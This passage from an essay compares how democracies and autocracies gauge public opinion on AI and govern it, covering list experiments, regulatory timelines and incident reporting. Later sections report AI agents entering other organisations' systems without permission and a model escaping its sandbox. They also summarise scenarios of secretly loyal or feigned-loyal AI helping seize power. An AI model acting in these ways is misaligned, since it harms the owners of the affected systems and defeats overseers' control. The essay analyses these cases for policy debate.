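Online surveys miss people who are rarely online. Stanford HAI warns that in emerging economies they can overrepresent young, urban and educated people. The Melbourne team matched its samples to each population by age, gender and region where it could, but half of all its respondents had a university education. Differences between countries remained after the team controlled for age and education. This makes the differences more credible, but it doesn't show how people who never join online panels would have answered.

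The UAE results are also a poor guide to what citizens think of their rulers' AI policy, because Ipsos interviewed adult residents, most of whom are foreigners. Among those foreigners, professionals such as accountants probably join online panels more often than construction workers do.

Economic growth is a less political explanation for enthusiasm about AI. People whose incomes rose quickly as new technology spread have some reason to expect the same from AI. In the Melbourne study, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The emerging group includes democracies such as Brazil and South Africa. Edelman also found that Brazilians were about twice as likely as Americans to embrace AI. But such optimism can fade quickly, as it did in Brazil, where the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% in 2022 to 44% in 2024.

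Censorship can change what people sincerely believe. A person who has read many stories about Chinese AI successes and few about failures may really trust Chinese regulators. In China, 49% of respondents knew of laws or policies on AI, compared with 17% across all the countries surveyed. State media have given those rules a lot of favourable coverage, so some of the trust may come from publicity.

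The same survey question can mean different things under different regimes. In China, 58% of respondents were concerned that AI-made content or bots were manipulating elections. China has no competitive national elections, so they may have been thinking of foreign countries or simply agreeing that manipulation sounds bad.

Fear can also distort survey results. Under social or political pressure, people may state opinions they don't hold, which political scientists call preference falsification. A Chinese respondent cannot be sure that a survey is anonymous, and has little to gain from criticising the government to a stranger. Some people may avoid the question instead of lying. Pew found that in a handful of countries, people who did not support the governing party were less likely to answer its question on regulating AI.

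### How a list experiment works

Researchers can estimate concealed opinions with a list experiment, which doesn't require respondents to reveal their individual views. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I watched a film last week". The treatment group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government lets AI companies take too many risks". Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones.

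Suppose the control group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.6. Because researchers assigned people to the groups at random, both groups should agree with about 2.0 of the harmless statements. The sensitive statement must account for the other 0.6, so about 60% of people agree with it. If only 35% agreed when asked directly, then roughly 25% were hiding their view.

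This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 if the same 1,000 people were asked directly. The method also doesn't protect anyone who agrees with all five statements, so researchers try to choose harmless statements that few people would accept in full.

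### Concealed opinion in China

Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, tested four common measures of regime support on Chinese internet users. They used both direct questions and list experiments, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower in the list experiments. The gap was largest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Online surveys about AI tend to over-represent several of these groups, so self-censorship may affect their results especially strongly.

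In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but between 50% and 70% did in list experiments. They consider this an upper limit, since some people may hide their opposition even in list experiments. They conclude that scholars should stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China.

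That conclusion probably goes too far, because list experiments also have errors. People may count less carefully when a list is longer. If this made the treatment group report 0.2 fewer statements on average, estimated support for the party would fall by 20 percentage points even if no one lied. Researchers can reduce this error by giving the control group a fifth statement that is false for almost everyone, so both lists are the same length.

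Careless answers cause another error. Respondents who pick a number at random will average 2.0 on a four-item list and 2.5 on a five-item list, and the difference of 0.5 looks like 50% agreement. If true support were 90% and a fifth of respondents answered this way, the estimate would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, and the missing 8 points would look like hidden opposition.

A real gap may also have a milder cause than fear of the police. People in democracies exaggerate how often they vote or give to charity too, and a Chinese respondent may praise the government out of patriotism or politeness. Still, no single one of these objections would explain gaps of 25 points or more, and a fair number of people probably did hold back.

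Neither study asked about AI, so it would be wrong to subtract 25 points from every Chinese figure. Saying that a chatbot makes mistakes is much safer than saying that the party does. Concealment probably has little effect on answers about how excited people are about AI, and more on answers about whether the government regulates it well. List experiments could test this, but they would not correct for censorship, because people who sincerely believe one-sided news are not concealing their views.

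### What a survey cannot replace

Unlike a comment period, a survey with a good random sample includes people who lack the time or confidence to write to a regulator. A ruler could also learn from an honest survey what local officials leave out of their reports.

Survey questions limit which preferences people can express. The 86% of Chinese respondents who asked for action on AI misinformation had no way to say whether they meant clearer labels on fake videos or more power for censors, so the government could cite their answers in support of either. People's answers can also change after they hear the arguments, as some did in Taiwan's assembly.

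A survey also gives respondents no way to act on their answers. An American who thinks federal regulation will not go far enough can vote for another candidate, but a Chinese respondent who thinks the same about China's regulation cannot. Chinese officials are also free to ignore survey results or never publish them.

National averages are also a poor substitute for protest by people with a lot at stake. A national sample of 1,000 would include hardly any of the Wuhan taxi drivers who protested against robotaxis, and would give a driver who might lose his income the same weight as someone who never takes a taxi.

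## Does limiting public input make AI governance faster or safer?

Ignoring drivers, parents and survey respondents might be worthwhile if it let a government act sooner or prevent more harm. The table lists three arguments for limiting public input and three against.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| For: coordination | AI needs money, data and customers. A state that controls all three can direct them at one goal. | The state builds AI faster than a democracy can. |
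| For: speed | AI changes quickly. An executive that needs nobody's agreement can issue rules sooner. | Rules arrive before the harm does. |
| For: stopping power | Some projects may be too dangerous to continue. Nobody can veto the ruler's order to stop. | Dangerous projects end sooner. |
| Against: hidden failures | Rulers can fix only what they know about. Censorship and fear keep bad news from them. | Failures last longer. |
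| Against: state projects | A regulator must be able to overrule a project's backers. The backer is often the ruler. | State-backed AI escapes control. |
| Against: fewer helpers | Abuse of power needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could replace them. | Abuse meets less resistance. |

### Coordinating money, data and companies

The legal scholar Angela Zhang made the coordination argument in a September 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, also published in The Strategist as *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*. Governments such as China's want facial recognition to watch their populations, which makes them large customers for AI companies. Zhang cites research by David Yang and co-authors, who found that Chinese AI companies with government contracts tend to be more innovative and commercially successful because the contracts give them training data. In the UAE, companies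 could train on anonymised hospital records, and state funds supply capital. She concludes that a democracy could not copy the UAE's approach.

This evidence applies better to facial recognition than to frontier models, because police footage is ideal for training software to recognise faces but much less useful for training a chatbot. Zhang also wrote that the UAE had unrestricted access to advanced chips, yet by 2025 it was making promises to the US government to get them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) reports that, as of April 2025, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. American chip restrictions explain part of China's lag, so the rankings don't prove that coordination is useless.

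Zhang's argument is also about building AI, which is different from governing it well. She counts lax enforcement of privacy and copyright law as an advantage for developers, but it harms patients and authors, who have little say in it.

### How long three sets of rules took

| | China's generative AI rules | Vietnam's AI law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public draft | 11 April 2023 | 29 September 2025 | 21 April 2021 |
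| Final text | 13 July 2023 | 10 December 2025 | March 2024 (Parliament's vote) |
| In force | 15 August 2023 | 1 March 2026 | 1 August 2024 |
| Days from draft to force | 126 | 153 | 1,198 |
| Later start dates | None | Up to September 2027 for some existing systems | August 2025 for general-purpose models, December 2027 for most high-risk systems |
| Scope | Generative AI offered to the public | Most AI systems | Most AI systems and general-purpose models, in 27 countries |

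The EU took more than nine times as long as China, but it was writing a far broader law. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, which were not in the 2021 draft, are a fairer comparison. They took about 32 months from the Council's first provision, in December 2022, to the date they began to apply, which is still nearly eight times as long as the Chinese rules took.

China also had a head start because, as Brussee points out, the CAC was largely reusing mechanisms from its 2022 rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. The EU is ahead of China on a comprehensive AI law, which China does not have. Vietnam has one, but it passed the law quickly partly by leaving the details for later.

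Public comment explains very little of the difference in speed. It took 29 of China's 126 days, so dropping it would have saved a month at most. The EU spent most of its time getting agreement between institutions that could each block the law. National governments needed about 20 months to settle their position on the 2021 draft, and Parliament needed another six. A single executive could have skipped those stages, but then representatives whom voters can replace would have had no say in the law.

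Democratic executives can also move quickly when they act alone. The US Commerce Department eased chip exports to the UAE without taking public comment, and Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models needed no vote in Congress. Speed seems to depend mostly on how many institutions must agree.

### Did haste cause the data export reversal?

The CAC did not rush China's 2022 rules on sending data abroad, but it effectively reversed many of them in 2024. It published a draft in October 2021 and the final rules in July 2022, taking more than twice as long as it took over the generative AI rules, which have needed no comparable reversal. The more important difference is probably that the CAC softened its generative AI draft in 2023, before the rules took effect, but kept data export requirements that its own staff could not carry out.

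Brussee uses the case to show why even a regulator with firm views should want outside comments. A company with hundreds of routine transfers to report could have told officials roughly how many applications to expect. Businesses did raise concerns, so the agency's problem was mainly that it faced too little pressure to use the information it had.

The reversal also shows that an executive can correct its own mistake without legislative approval, as the CAC did about 20 months after the final rules. The EU's slower process did not guarantee workable rules either, since lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk provisions before most of them had applied.

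### The power to stop a project

China showed with Manus that it can stop an AI deal. If the officials who stopped it decided that a training run was too dangerous, a Chinese company would have little chance of resisting.

There seems to be no public record of a non-democratic government using this power against a frontier model out of concern that it might cause a disaster. The Manus decision was about a foreign buyer, not a dangerous model. China's government has also rejected American calls for a slower pace. Some democratic institutions have similar powers on paper. The EU's AI Office, for example, can restrict or recall a model.

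A ruler who can cancel a project without facing a veto can also continue one that his scientists consider reckless. The stopping argument therefore holds only if the ruler recognises the danger and cares more about it than about falling behind rivals.

### How failures become known

In the best-known example of censorship hiding a danger, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new illness. An engineer who sees a model misbehave could face similar pressure, but there is no documented case of censorship keeping an AI failure from a national leader. China's leaders also receive private reports from ministries and companies.

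Failures have become public more easily in some democracies. During 2026, AI agents at American companies got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The next month, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

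A Senate subcommittee then held a public hearing on 30 September. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) also describes a lawsuit in which a non-profit group asks a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

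In Australia, the public learned when each side knew about one incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released on 23 November after a senator asked for them:

- On 19 June, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health statistics.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident.
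- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems.
- On 11 September, government staff noticed the email.
- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident.

OpenAI told the government 83 days after the event and about four weeks after recording it. The prime minister said this took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). The documents also embarrassed the government because they showed how slowly its offices had passed the warning to each other.

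At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company should have given notice of the breach sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Legislators could question the company only because it had volunteered the information. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

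Some public bodies can also find problems themselves. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, published covert tests of whether four leading chatbots would help with serious violence. It named the products and printed the companies' replies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had requested the work and plans hearings when she takes over the Senate's homeland security committee in January, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

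China relies more on reports to officials. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, most network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, and critical infrastructure operators must do so within one hour. Chinese officials may therefore learn of some breaches far sooner than Australian officials did. But an organisation can report only intrusions it notices, and the Australian agency had noticed nothing. It is unclear whether these rules would require a developer to report that its own agent had broken into someone else's system.

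They also do not require an announcement to the general public. Officials can announce a failure if they choose, and in November the planning agency called for companies to disclose incidents. But so far CAICT has published safety results without naming the systems, and the public learned of the sandbox escape by Moonshot's Kimi K3 from British testers. Outsiders cannot tell whether a shorter list of Chinese incidents reflects safer models, fewer tests or more secrecy.

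Publicity doesn't guarantee a remedy. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several American senators supported more incident reporting, but the September hearing ended without agreement on what to do. Hawley and a Democratic colleague, Chris Murphy, later announced a bill that would make developers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking by their agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* notes that Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation. By the end of November, public questioning had produced admissions and proposals, but no new American law.

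### State systems that escape oversight

The Gulf best illustrates the argument about state projects, because the same few people there oversee AI and run the main AI companies. Zhang presents G42's ties to the state as a source of strength. But those ties would also make it hard for an Emirati official to order G42 to halt a project, though there is no public case of an official trying.

Democracies also fail to control their own AI systems, especially in policing and defence. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) followed six AI systems through ten stages, from the original idea to current use. They looked for features that help a government practise authoritarianism, such as collecting data from many sources or weakening oversight. They expected these features to differ greatly by regime type but found no clear pattern.

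| System | Place and use | A feature that enabled abuse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States, number-plate cameras | Police give vague reasons for searches, so audits reveal little | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain, finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion and no specific law limits them | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | Dismantled |
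| Lavender | Israel, choosing military targets | Analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds checking a target | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China, flagging "threats" | It combines data on daily life and targets Uyghurs | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow, paying for the metro by face | Police used it to find and detain protesters | Expanding |

The Moscow and Xinjiang systems are the most centralised of the six, so few people inside the state could object to them. With Flock, by contrast, businesses, neighbourhood associations and police forces each run their own cameras, and nobody is clearly responsible when someone misuses the network.

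These findings do not show that the regimes are equivalent. Sania and colleagues chose six well-documented systems and deliberately left factors that might counter abuse, such as courts or elections, for future work. They also found less information about oversight and safeguards for the Chinese, Russian and Israeli systems. Only Amsterdam's system is known to have ended through a formal decision, which city officials made after a series of bias audits. This one case shows that correction is possible in a democracy, but not how often it happens.

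### Rulers who depend on fewer people

None of these systems needed a frontier model. In Xinjiang, simple rules determined whom to detain, and police still had to carry out the detentions. Officers can refuse an order, warn a target or leak a document. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that much more advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

It describes three ways this could help someone seize power. A leader could openly make government and military AI obey him alone. An AI company's chief executive could secretly train a model to be loyal to him, and that model would then help make later models loyal to him too, including ones that armies use. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

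AI's open loyalty to a ruler matters most in a state whose courts and legislature are already weak. If a president orders troops to surround a rival's headquarters today, enough soldiers have to obey for the order to work. Robots trained to follow both the law and the president might obey an illegal order if nobody had specified which takes priority. A general strike would also lose much of its force if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and even the ruler's closest allies would become replaceable.

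Forethought offers scenarios for an AI-enabled coup rather than evidence that one has happened. In April 2025 it wrote that the danger depended on AI far more capable than any that then existed, able to outperform top human experts and control robots that could replace soldiers. It expected armies and governments to scrutinise these systems closely, and said methods for detecting hidden loyalties might improve. It applied its argument to democracies as well as autocracies.

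*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It argues that "machine loyalty" is not real loyalty, because governments cannot jail an AI agent or appeal to its conscience, and that automation would leave rulers with many unemployed and angry citizens. But a ruler needs obedience more than loyalty, and angry crowds threaten him less if machines provide his security. The paper's argument is stronger on reliability, since the agents in the 2026 incidents did things their developers had not authorised. Unreliable AI would do little to protect the population, however. Forethought warns that a coup might succeed with AI that only pretended to be loyal and later took power for itself.

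*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. This demand is fair, and it is easier to meet where rulers have already weakened the courts, the press and elections, because ordinary officials refusing to comply may be one of the few corrections left.

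AI could also strengthen institutions. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), the effect depends on whether AI mainly assists human oversight or replaces it. An auditor who uses AI to search a million contracts can catch more corruption, but if a ministry lets AI approve the contracts, there may be nobody left to report corruption. War makes replacement more likely because commanders want faster decisions.

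Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, auditing models for secret loyalties, and limiting how many military systems one person can command. It analyzes these remedies for democracies specifically, though it thinks many of the principles apply elsewhere. An autocrat would have good reason to check that his army's AI was not secretly loyal to a general or a foreign company, but much less reason to stop it from being openly loyal to him.
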